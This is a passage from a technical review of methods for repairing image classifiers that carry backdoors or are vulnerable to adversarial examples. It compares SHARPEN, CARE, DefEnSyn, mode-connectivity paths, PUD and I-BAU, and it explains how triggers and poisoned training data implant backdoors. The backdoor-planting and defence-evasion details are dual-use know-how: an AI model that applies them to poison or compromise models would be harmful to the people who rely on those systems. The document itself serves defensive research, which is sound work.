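SHARPEN raised clean accuracy in all three road-sign cases, by 4.67% on average. But the poisoned networks started at 86.08% to 87.93%, while the unpoisoned ResNet18 in Sun and colleagues' adversarial experiment has 98.98%, so poisoning had apparently lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points. The gains may therefore be a partial recovery of that loss, although Sun and colleagues do not test this. Perhaps the backdoor also made the network label some clean signs as "speed limit 20", the attacker's class, and weakening the backdoor corrected those labels.

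The best of the three repaired networks was still more than five points less accurate than the unpoisoned one. These backdoors are also easier to notice than the ones Gu and colleagues planted, which lowered accuracy on road signs by at most three points.

### Why CARE failed on VGG16

CARE had almost no effect on the VGG16 backdoors. It reduced attack success by 0.00%, 1.75% and 0.75%, and lowered accuracy by about 2% each time. On VGG13 and ResNet18, it reduced attack success by 83% to 100%, so its developers' measurement method does not fully explain the near-perfect results in their own experiments.

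CARE has to intervene on every hidden neuron, one at a time. For VGG16 this took about nine and a half hours (34,324 seconds), and the search for new weights took another hour and a half. SHARPEN needed about three minutes for both steps. Sun and colleagues do not explain why CARE's repair also failed. One likely reason is that CARE keeps a fixed share of the neurons, so in a large network the swarm still has many weights to search.

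Sun and colleagues also may not have used the best settings for CARE. In four of the six cases on the smaller networks, its repairs reduced accuracy by between 5.43% and 13.42%. Following CARE's own procedure would have meant rejecting all four repairs and increasing α.

### Results against adversarial examples

For the adversarial case, Sun and colleagues used FGSM with ε set to 0.01 and 0.05, aiming at the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10 and "speed limit 20" on the road signs. They collected successful adversarial examples and divided them into one set for the repair and another for the test. PIAT, a form of adversarial training, replaces SAU as the specialised method. The changes are percentages, as before:

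| Method | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Road signs: attack success | Road signs: accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | −95.00 | −0.66 | −99.80 | −0.37 | 96.89 |
| CARE | −90.10 | −2.05 | −96.20 | −2.04 | 91.11 |
| IR | −99.90 | −14.38 | −86.20 | −7.93 | 81.90 |
| INNER | −72.20 | −0.11 | −99.50 | −10.19 | 80.70 |
| PIAT | −82.37 | 0.00 | −73.45 | −3.16 | 76.33 |
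| APRNN | −68.60 | −0.57 | −96.70 | −33.98 | 65.38 |
| AI-Lancet | −59.50 | −1.26 | −27.90 | −1.92 | 42.11 |

SHARPEN cut attack success rates from 80% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to about 0.1% on road signs, much larger improvements than NNrepair's. It is unclear why the rates started at 80% and 70% if the examples were all successful attacks. CARE's second place is notable because its developers did not test it on adversarial examples.

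However, these figures come from a fixed set of attack examples made against the unrepaired network, so they do not measure resistance to new ones. This probably puts PIAT at a disadvantage, because adversarial training is meant to protect against new examples. Attack success also counts only answers with the target label, so a repair could lower it by making the network slightly less likely to answer "airplane", without making it much more stable in general.

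That would help explain how changing so few neurons could have such a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour throughout the network. Changing a few dozen neurons is unlikely to correct that, but it could weaken the route to one particular label, which is a much smaller task.

### Did the methods find the right neurons?

Both CARE and SHARPEN depend on picking neurons well, so their developers checked whether other neurons would have served. CARE's developers ran the same search on neurons chosen in different ways. This is how much each version reduced the three backdoors:

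| Network | CARE's choice | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random | All neurons, in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 100% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
| Clothing | 99.7% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |

The search over all neurons had not converged when its time ran out, so part of CARE's advantage may be speed.

SHARPEN's test gave an even clearer result. On the VGG13 network with the BadNets backdoor, changing random neurons reduced attack success by 0.51%, while changing the chosen neurons reduced it by 99.12%. For FGSM, the figures were 0.48% and 95.00%. Changing the neurons with the lowest suspicion scores had as little effect as changing random ones.

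Changing randomly chosen neurons did reduce unfairness, by 36.36% in SHARPEN's test of racial unfairness in income predictions. In CARE's six fairness repairs, it reduced unfairness by 74% on average, more than the 62% achieved by changing the neurons CARE selected, but accuracy fell by about 12 points instead of 1.5. The causes of unfairness may be spread over much of a network, so that changing almost any part has some effect. A backdoor seems to depend on fewer neurons, which fits the earlier suggestion that it is easier to repair because its errors share a cause.

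Still, outperforming random neurons is an easy test to pass. Most neurons in a large network have little influence on any particular output, so a random handful would be a poor choice for changing it even if no neuron were especially responsible for the failure. A stricter test would use random neurons with as much influence on the attacker's label as the suspects. The best neurons for repairing one failure may also not be the best for overall accuracy. Sohn and colleagues found that Arachne's full localisation corrected more of the targeted errors than choosing weights by gradient alone, but that choosing by gradient led to slightly higher accuracy.

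*BDefects4NN* (2024) provides a more direct check. Its database contains 1,654 backdoored networks with labels on the infected neurons, so researchers can compare the neurons a method picks with the labels. The networks cover four attacks, four architectures and three datasets. The six methods for finding faulty neurons and two repair techniques tested on them had limited effectiveness. SHARPEN came later and has not yet been tested this way. Its developers cite as evidence that changing the chosen neurons suppresses the backdoor, but a repair can also do that by blocking the backdoor's effect later in the network.

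### Separate settings for separate networks

SHARPEN uses the same two stages for every failure, but the user has to specify the failure, supply the failing inputs, define L_pro and set the weights in the objective. Sun and colleagues adjust these weights to the task, the severity of the failure and the user's priorities. The values of 20, 1, 0.001, 40 and 5 are for backdoors. They tested how sensitive the repair is to these weights in only one case, BadNets on VGG13.

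Sun and colleagues repair each failure in a different network. Each of the three backdoors has its own network, and the FGSM experiments use unpoisoned ones. The same objective could include both a property loss for triggered images and one for adversarial examples, and CMA-ES could minimise it unchanged. Sun and colleagues do not try this, or measure whether repairing a backdoor with SHARPEN makes a network harder to fool with FGSM. The repair might even make the network easier to fool, given the side effects that led Chen and colleagues to develop INNER.

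## Frozen neurons, inserted programs and paths between models

The repairs described so far adjust a few of a network's weights. IDNN instead holds the outputs of a few neurons constant, and DefEnSyn inserts a short program between two layers. Mode connectivity changes every weight at once by moving along a path from one trained network to another.

### Freezing neurons

IDNN (2024) repairs a network by freezing neurons, so that each one gives the same output whatever the input. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose freezing removes the misbehaviour. It needs no search for new weights, unlike CARE, which forces neurons to fixed values only to find those that may be causing the problem.

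Sun and colleagues classify IDNN as a change to the network's structure rather than to its weights, but a change of weights could have the same effect. If a frozen neuron always outputs c and feeds a neuron in the next layer through a weight w, it always adds w·c to that neuron's sum. Adding w·c to that neuron's bias and then setting w to zero gives the same result.

Freezing a neuron also removes any useful contribution it made to the output. In the small network that illustrated NNrepair, N2 was the faulty neuron on X4. Freezing N2 at zero makes the outputs y0 = 2·N3 and y1 = 1.5·N3. This corrects X4, but it assigns every input that activates N3 to class 0, including X1, which belongs in class 1. Neurons that fire only when a trigger is present, like those Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign networks, are much better candidates, because freezing them at zero changes nothing on clean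 images.

IDNN's developers tested it on backdoors, unfairness and weak classes (classes the network recognises poorly), but not on adversarial examples. They report that it beat earlier methods on all three tasks while freezing very few neurons, although it came second to SHARPEN in Sun and colleagues' later comparison on unfairness. Repairing a weak class is similar to repairing low accuracy, but Arachne's repair of the cat class barely raised overall accuracy.

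### A short program between two layers

*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) treats a classifier as two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the remaining layers turn the features into a score for each class. In the paper's experiments, the encoder is every layer but the last and produces 256 to 512 features. The method, DefEnSyn, leaves both parts unchanged and inserts a program between them that overwrites a few of the features.

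Each instruction gives one feature a new value. This can be a constant, another feature, or the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two of these, or taking their minimum or maximum. If an instruction would divide by zero, the program skips it. DefEnSyn produced this program for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

v3 = v100 + 3.267

v136 = v2 / v51

v121 = −3.761

The program replaces feature 3 with feature 100 plus a constant, and feature 136 with feature 2 divided by feature 51. It sets feature 121 to −3.761 on every image, which amounts to freezing a neuron. It leaves the other features unchanged.

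Such crude replacements can work because features are partly redundant and an attack affects some more than others. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, feature 4 was one of the ten features that an attack changed most. It was strongly negatively correlated with feature 8, which the attack changed less. Replacing feature 4 with feature 8 times a negative constant could therefore remove some of the attack's effect without changing the answer on ordinary images.

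### Learning which features to use

The hard part is choosing the features. With 100 features and no constants, there are about 6 million possible programs of one instruction and 36 trillion of two, and DefEnSyn allows up to ten. Building a program by always adding the best next instruction is unreliable, because extending a good program can make it worse.

DefEnSyn keeps two sets of probabilities, one for choosing the features to overwrite and one for choosing the features that supply the new values. Every feature starts out equally likely. The search then goes as follows:

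1. Generate a million random programs of one instruction, choosing features according to the probabilities.
2. Score each program on a training set of 750 images. The score is the number of attacked images that the network now classifies correctly, plus λ times the number of clean ones.
3. Average the scores of all the programs that used a given feature, and make features with high averages more likely.
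4. Repeat with programs of two instructions, then three, and so on up to ten. Stop early if the total score of the best programs rises by less than 1%.

A million samples cover a good part of the one-instruction programs but almost none of the longer ones. The search therefore uses short programs to find promising features, which it then tries more often in long programs. The search is fairly quick because DefEnSyn stores the features of each clean and attacked image and reruns only the last layer for each program. On the larger classifiers, it took between 0.9 and 2.2 hours on a server with eight GPUs.

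The user sets λ to balance the two kinds of accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, a λ of 1 gave 85.53% accuracy on clean images and 83.55% on attacked ones. Raising λ to 100 increased accuracy on clean images by only 0.06 points and reduced it on attacked images by more than six.

### Why the program changes from one query to the next

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider attackers who cannot see inside the network but can submit images and read its scores. A typical attack changes the image a little, checks whether the score for the correct class has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. An attacker could repeat these steps against a fixed program until the attack succeeded.

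DefEnSyn therefore keeps the 30 best programs that each overwrite a different set of features, and picks one at random for each input. When a score changes, the attacker can't tell whether the cause was the edit to the image or a different program.

The next table shows the results. The first six rows are for ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes and up to 22 million parameters, much larger than the networks NNrepair repaired. L∞ attacks, such as FGSM, limit the change to any single input value, L2 attacks limit the square root of the summed squared changes, and L0 attacks limit the number of pixels changed. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost under attack that the repair recovered.

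| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Square, L∞ | 79.72% → 79.52% | 7.69% → 77.38% | 97% |
| DeiT | Square, L∞ | 79.21% → 78.77% | 4.99% → 76.44% | 96% |
| ResNet18 | Square, L2 | 71.36% → 71.15% | 55.97% → 70.96% | 97% |
| ViT | Square, L2 | 69.33% → 69.28% | 54.21% → 69.21% | 99% |
| ResNet18 | Pixle, L0 | 71.04% → 69.98% | 10.71% → 40.75% | 50% |
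| ResNet18 | Sparse-RS, L0 | 71.79% → 70.46% | 6.56% → 65.00% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Backdoor (one program) | 72.26% → 70.69% | 15.89% → 43.06% | 48% |

The average gains are 71 points against L∞ attacks, 15 against L2 and 44 against L0. The L2 gain is small only because those attacks did little damage. The L0 figure is the average of 30 points against Pixle and 58 against Sparse-RS. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.33 points on ImageNet and 1.57 on the backdoored network.

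Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also ran these attacks anew on the defended networks, which is a stricter test than the fixed attack sets in the NNrepair and SHARPEN experiments.

### What the randomness contributes

With a single program instead of 30, robust accuracy against the Square attack did not improve. DefEnSyn had chosen that program for its score on images produced by attacking the original network, but the Square attack could query the repaired network. Robust accuracy rose as the number of programs increased and levelled off at about 20.

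Another experiment separates the effect of randomness from that of the search. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen defended ResNet18 against the L∞ Square attack with a completely random program for each input. Clean accuracy fell from 71.88% to 27.09%, but accuracy under attack was 26.21%, so the attack had almost no further effect. With DefEnSyn's programs, clean accuracy was 70.83% and accuracy under attack was 65.00%. They conclude that the search matters, and it clearly does for clean accuracy, but the resistance itself seems to come mostly from confusing the attacker.

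An attacker might get around this by submitting each image many times and averaging the scores, which would take many more queries. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ran the attacks only with default settings. An attacker with full access to the network would not need the queries. Adversarial training does not depend on unpredictable answers for its protection. It reached 52% and 54% accuracy under attack on the first two networks but lowered clean accuracy by 14 and 12 points.

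### The backdoor that NNrepair barely repaired

The backdoor experiment uses NNrepair's backdoored CIFAR-10 network. DefEnSyn raised the network's accuracy on triggered images by 27.17 points with one program and by 18.29 points with 30 programs, while NNrepair raised it by 3.77 points.

Here the single program did better because the trigger is the same on every image and the attacker does not adapt it. Choosing a program at random therefore can't confuse the attacker, and only means using the best program less often.

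The comparison with NNrepair is not entirely even, because NNrepair's last-layer repair used five failing inputs per class, while DefEnSyn's standard training set has 750 images, each in a clean and an attacked version. DefEnSyn may need fewer images, at least against other attacks. On a different CIFAR-10 classifier, ten training images raised accuracy under the Square attack by almost 20 points, and the gains levelled off at 250. For a backdoor repair, the defender also has to know the trigger well enough to stamp it on images to make the attacked versions. Even the better of the two backdoor repairs leaves 57% of triggered images misclassified.

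### A separate set of programs for each attack

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen synthesised separate programs for each attack. They defended ResNet18 against four attacks (Square in its L∞ and L2 forms, Pixle and Sparse-RS), but they report no test of programs made for one attack against another. They note that DefEnSyn could be given an attack that combines several, but they did not try this. DefEnSyn is therefore one method only in that the same procedure can be rerun for each attack.

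A combined defence would also have to compromise on the number of programs. A single program works best against the backdoor but does nothing against the Square attack. Thirty programs could defend against both, but would do about nine points worse on triggered images.

PatchPro, from the same year, also repairs networks with patches. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents it as a way to improve local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same answer for all inputs close to a given one. Its developers were responding to repairs that lacked theoretical guarantees, which DefEnSyn also lacks.

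### A path between two networks

Suppose that two networks have the same architecture but were trained separately, so that their weights are quite different. Earlier research on mode connectivity had shown that a curved path can often join the two sets of weights, and that every network along it has a low loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used such paths for repair. Their path is a quadratic Bézier curve:

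φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two trained networks, and t runs from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second. θ is a third full set of weights that determines how the path bends. At t = 0.1, for example, each weight is 0.81 times its value in w₁ plus 0.18 times its value in θ plus 0.01 times its value in w₂.

To find θ, the defender keeps the two end networks fixed and repeatedly picks a random t, builds the network at that point on the path, measures its loss on clean images and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The defender then takes one point on the path as the repaired network.

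Zhao and colleagues tried this on pairs of backdoored networks. They poisoned a tenth of the training images, using a white block as the trigger, and at least 98% of triggered test images then got the attacker's label. The next table compares the path with plain fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate:

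| Clean images used | CIFAR-10, path | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | SVHN, path | SVHN, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88%, 1.1% | 84%, 1.5% | 96%, 2.5% | 96%, 14% |
| 1,000 | 83%, 0.8% | 82%, 0.9% | 94%, 3% | 94%, 7% |
| 500 | 80%, 1.5% | 78%, 0.5% | 93%, 3.6% | 91%, 29% |
| 250 | 77%, 3.3% | 74%, 1.9% | 89%, 4.3% | 89%, 63% |
| 50 | 63%, 2.5% | 46%, 2.8% | 82%, 16% | 76%, 60% |

The backdoored CIFAR-10 networks started at 85% and 87% accuracy on clean images. The repair didn't lower their accuracy when it used 2,500 clean images, but lowered it by over 20 percentage points when it used 50. The number of clean images had much less effect on the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the path did but kept less accuracy. On SVHN, fine-tuning kept about as much accuracy as the path, except with the fewest images, but often left the backdoor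 in place.

With another architecture on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 500 or fewer images kept three to six percentage points more clean accuracy than the path did. However, attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for models from the path.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether triggered images were classified correctly after the repair. Except near the ends of the path, the error on triggered images followed much the same curve as the error on clean ones, so the repair had generally restored the correct labels rather than replacing the attacker's label with another wrong one.

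### Why a backdoor fades along the path

Changing the weights is not enough by itself to explain the repair. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to the difference between the models at the two ends of the path. Clean accuracy fell below 25%, but the networks still gave the attacker's label to at least 91% of triggered images.

A more likely reason is that the path is trained only on clean images. This training reinforces correct answers on ordinary inputs but not the response to a white block, so that response can fade. Fine-tuning probably weakens backdoors in the same way.

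The same procedure also worked against an attacker who alters the weights of a trained network so that it misclassifies a few chosen images. In all the published comparisons, none of the four planted errors remained after the repair, even when it used only 50 clean images.

### Choosing a point without seeing the attack

The defender needs two networks to build a path, and few people who download a pretrained network have a second one with the same architecture. For a single backdoored network, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean images and connecting the original to the copy. But in their example, the copy had already lost the backdoor after fine-tuning on 2,000 images. With a path trained on 250 images, the attack failed completely at t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than the copy's. The defender therefore seems to have little reason to use the path instead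 of the copy.

The defender must also choose t without being able to measure the attack success rate. The results in the table are for t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 on SVHN, and another network did best at 0.7. Zhao and colleagues recommend moving along the path until clean accuracy is six points below that of the end network, or ten points if the defender has only a small clean set to measure it on. Following this rule would reduce clean accuracy a good deal more than the table suggests. The rule may not always determine a t, because accuracy may never fall that far. Between two untampered CIFAR-10 networks, a path trained on 2,500 images never lost more than about five points.

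Fine-tuning poses a similar problem. With 1,000 clean images, fine-tuning at a lower learning rate kept more clean accuracy than the path did but left an attack success rate of about 40%. The defender would have seen the higher accuracy but not the attack success rate.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects this defence, trains a whole path of backdoored networks and releases only the two ends. The defender's new path still removed the backdoor between about t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 clean images, accuracy was 90% and the attack success rate was 3.8%. The safe part of the path was shorter, though, and a defender who had chosen t = 0.1 might have kept the backdoor.

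### Adversarial examples and the barrier on the path

For adversarial examples, Zhao and colleagues used the path to study networks rather than to repair them. They used the entire training set to join pairs of ordinary networks, pairs of adversarially trained networks, and mixed pairs. At nine points on each path, they ran a new ten-step projected gradient descent attack with an ε of 8/255.

The loss on clean images stayed low along all the paths. The loss on adversarial examples rose between the ends in every case, and Zhao and colleagues call this rise a robustness loss barrier. Between two adversarially trained networks, every network they tested on the path was easier to fool than either end, so a defender would do better to keep one of the original two.

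This is the reverse of the backdoor result, probably because clean training affects the two failures differently. Poisoned images create a backdoor, which fades when training continues without them. Ordinary training produces networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples in the first place, so more of it is unlikely to make them resistant.

Zhao and colleagues found that the height of the barrier closely followed the curvature of the loss around each image. If an attack moves an image x a distance ε in the direction u of the gradient, the loss becomes approximately

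L(x) + ε·‖∇ₓL(x)‖ + ½ε²·uᵀHu

where H, the input Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They argue that the first two terms hardly change along the path because the clean loss is constant, which leaves the curvature to explain the barrier.

The argument has a gap. For the gradients to be equal, the losses must be equal at every point near x, not only at x. But then the curvatures would be equal too, and there would be no barrier to explain. The correlation was measured, so it does not depend on the proof.

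Training the path on adversarial examples instead of clean images removed the barrier between two ordinary networks and between two adversarially trained ones, but not between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several networks from a path. This lowered the success rate of adversarial examples only from 85% to 79%, even though the attacker had made them for one of the networks at the ends of the path and knew nothing about the path itself.

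*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) extends the idea of an adversarially trained path to several kinds of attack. An ordinary path between a network trained against L∞ attacks and one trained against L2 attacks did not yield networks that resisted a mixture of the two, so the method generates adversarial examples of both kinds during path training and adjusts the path to withstand them. It therefore lacks the main advantage of Zhao and colleagues' backdoor repair, which needed only a modest number of clean images and no examples of the attack.

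## Adversarial training as a shared defence against backdoors and perturbations

Clean images were enough to weaken the backdoors in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but networks trained only on clean images are easy to fool with adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the usual remedy, teaches a network to give the same answer when its input changes a little. A trigger is also a change to the input, so the same training might also remove backdoors, leaving a network that resists both attacks. In some experiments adversarial training almost eliminated a backdoor, but in others it made one much easier to plant.

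### The worst nearby input

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the objective as

min_θ Σᵢ max_{x'ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ)} ℓ(f_θ(x'ᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss, and B(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of xᵢ that the trainer wants the network to withstand. The attacker's task, the "max", is to find the version x'ᵢ in that set with the highest loss, and the trainer's task, the "min", is to adjust the weights so that even this version gets the right label.

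Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, as in FGSM. If a step takes the image outside the permitted set, PGD moves it back to the edge before continuing. Trainers run this attack on every batch, so with five steps per image, training needs about six times as many backward passes as usual.

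The choice of B matters a great deal for backdoors. If B is set by a small L∞ limit, training never includes anything like a white square in the corner, which changes its pixels by far more than the limit. Gao and colleagues also consider spatial perturbations, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

### Where a backdoored network's mistakes go

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, argue that networks' weaknesses to these two attacks are connected. They ran an untargeted adversarial attack, which tries to cause any wrong answer, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The wrong answers were spread about evenly over the ten classes when the network had no backdoor, but when it had one, over 40% of the adversarial examples got the backdoor's target label. The attack used no information about the trigger or the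 target. The same thing happened with every target label, with several kinds of trigger and on other data sets.

Niu and colleagues think the adversarial attack finds the neurons the backdoor uses, because activating them is an easy way to change the network's answer. To test this, they compared the values in the last convolutional layer for different versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for the backdoored network were on average 0.75 to 0.97 away from triggered images, depending on the backdoor, and 1.60 to 2.64 away from adversarial examples made for a clean network. The difference was sometimes smaller on German road signs, such as 0.87 against 1.18 for the BadNets trigger.

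Some of the similarity in this comparison may come from the shared label rather than from the trigger's neurons. Many of these adversarial examples get the same label as the triggered images, and images that a network puts in the same class usually have similar values just before the output. Comparing the adversarial examples with ordinary images of the target class would help to separate the two effects.

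They also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern P added to the image. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P is the part of it that points along P, then under certain assumptions

|r_P| / |r| ≥ aℓ|P|² / √(a²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + √2·K/(e^τ + K))²), with a = √2 − 1

where ℓ is the number of poisoned images, K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates the clean images. The right-hand side grows with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, but it never exceeds about 0.38. A random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, would typically score less than 0.02, so the theorem does show a real alignment. It does not go as far as the paper's statement that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, since an angle of 67 degrees between them would satisfy it.

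### Removing the backdoor first

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender who has never seen the trigger can use them in its place. Giving them their correct labels and training on them teaches the network that the trigger's features can go with any class. Niu and colleagues build a repair method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), on this idea. It starts from a backdoored network and a sample of images, a tenth of the training set in their experiments, that may itself contain poisoned images. The defender first removes suspicious images with SPECTRE, an existing statistical filter, and then repeats these steps:

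1. Attack the current network with an untargeted attack on each remaining image, and fine-tune the network on the results with the images' original labels.
2. Fine-tune again on the unaltered images, to recover clean accuracy.
3. Update a second network, the teacher, whose weights η are a running average of the repaired network's weights θ: η ← αη + (1 − α)θ, with α at 0.99 for the first few steps and 0.999 after that. The fine-tuning in step 1 also penalises disagreement with the teacher.
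4. Compare the teacher's outputs on every image with those of the original backdoored network. A poisoned image should get the attacker's label from one and its true label from the other, so the defender removes the images with the greatest disagreement and applies SPECTRE again.
5. Train on the removed images in reverse, raising the loss on the attacker's label, with a penalty that keeps the weights from changing too much.

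The teacher is the finished network. In the early rounds, step 1 mostly acts on the backdoor. As the backdoor fades, the attack exploits other weaknesses instead, and step 1 becomes ordinary adversarial training.

A defender who has clean images can do steps 1 and 2 once and skip the rest, which Niu and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, using 5% of the training set, it lowered attack success from about 100% to between 0.5% and 1.4% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Plain fine-tuning on the same images left attack success at 4.1% to 12.8% and reduced clean accuracy by up to nine points, so the adversarial examples clearly help, whatever the reason.

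### One network under two attacks

PUD reduced all five backdoors that Niu and colleagues tried to below 2%:

| Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after PUD | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0–100% | 0.3–1.4% | 0.1–2.6 points |
| German road signs | 95.8–100% | 0.2–0.9% | 0.2–1.5 points |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 86.1–99.9% | 0.3–1.5% | 1.1–4.9 points |

For adversarial examples, they compared PUD with ordinary training, standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant designed to balance clean and robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against PGD:

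| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.01%, 0.01% | 89.46%, 77.49% | 84.81%, 71.07% | 92.32%, 76.13% |
| German road signs | 99.36%, 11.80% | 92.16%, 70.77% | 94.3%, 74.01% | 98.45%, 68.46% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 98.67%, 3.64% | 94.31%, 79.18% | 91.26%, 77.75% | 94.54%, 79.89% |

On the ImageNet classes, robust accuracy is 79.89% and clean accuracy is 94.54% with PUD, compared with 3.64% and 98.67% for a normally trained network. These figures compare two networks rather than one network before and after repair. The backdoored networks in the other experiments started with clean accuracy between 94.0% and 97.5%. Standard adversarial training does almost exactly as well as PUD on these classes, but PUD has the advantage of also removing a backdoor.

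Only one experiment reports attack success rate, robust accuracy and clean accuracy for the same network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blend backdoor. PUD reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.55% and raised robust accuracy from 0.24% to 59.35%, but the third problem, low accuracy, became slightly worse, with clean accuracy falling from 94.67% to 92.01%. Because the same weights resist both the backdoor and adversarial perturbations, this result is much closer to the strong claim about one repaired network than any result from the weight-repair methods.

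The 59.35% is 17 points lower than the CIFAR-10 figure in the table above, and Niu and colleagues do not explain the difference or state the size of their PGD attack. The attack was probably weak, because standard adversarial training scored 77.49% in this comparison, while a different CIFAR-10 network that other researchers trained and attacked with a limit of 8/255 scored only 48.9%.

The same experiment shows that PUD, although a unified method, relies partly on separate components to address each failure. Adding the SPECTRE filter to an earlier version of the method raised robust accuracy from 50.64% to 61.13% but barely affected the backdoor. Adding the reverse training on poisoned images cut attack success from 1.15% to 0.48% but left robust accuracy unchanged.

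### I-BAU and SAU

PUD computes a different perturbation for every image, but many triggers are the same on all of them. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduces I-BAU, which looks for a single perturbation δ that does the most damage when added to all of the defender's n clean images:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In a backdoored network, the most damaging shared perturbation, δ, is likely to have much the same effect as the trigger. I-BAU adjusts the weights until the network labels the images correctly despite δ, then finds a new δ. Standard adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed while it updates the weights, whereas I-BAU's "implicit hypergradient" also accounts for how the worst δ changes with the weights.

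I-BAU's developers report that it was the only defence to work against all eleven backdoors they tested. It worked with as few as 100 clean images, and took 7.35 seconds on average to remove a backdoor with one trigger and one target. It did less well in tests by Niu and colleagues, where it left attack success below 5% on road signs but between 1.2% and 55.8% on the ten ImageNet classes. Its worst result there was against Blend, even though Blend uses the same faint pattern on every image and so should suit a method that looks for a shared perturbation.

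*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU, 2023) repairs a copy of the backdoored network and keeps the original for reference. It looks for adversarial examples that make both networks give the same wrong answer, because these are the most likely to depend on a backdoor the copy still has. It then trains the copy to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the original.

The second option can stop a network from giving the attacker's answer without restoring the correct one. In one test, SAU lowered the success of a BadNets backdoor from 99.98% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 45.4% to 39.95%. But only 6.27% of the triggered images got their correct label, and most got other wrong labels. I-BAU left the attack at 99.9% in the same test. SAU's uneven results in Sun and colleagues' comparison cover only attack success and clean accuracy, so they would not reveal this problem.

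### When the poison is still in the training set

PUD, I-BAU and SAU repair a network that somebody else has already trained. A developer might prefer to use adversarial training from the start, on data that could be poisoned. Three groups of researchers tested this and got quite different results.

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu used a clean-label backdoor. The attacker puts a small sticker on training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is harder to notice than relabelling, but the trigger is also harder for the network to learn. Weng and colleagues trained two networks on each poisoned data set, one normally and one with PGD:

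| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, a backdoor that hardly worked after ordinary training worked two times out of three after adversarial training. The effect persisted when Weng and colleagues made the attack less conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. When only 1% of the training images carried the sticker, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. A defence with mathematical guarantees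 against small perturbations also made the backdoor more effective.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. An ordinary network recognises a class partly by faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on features that survive perturbation. A bright sticker that appears only on images of one class is such a feature. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) recommended claiming only that robust networks more readily pick up triggers consistent with the image's true class, rather than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

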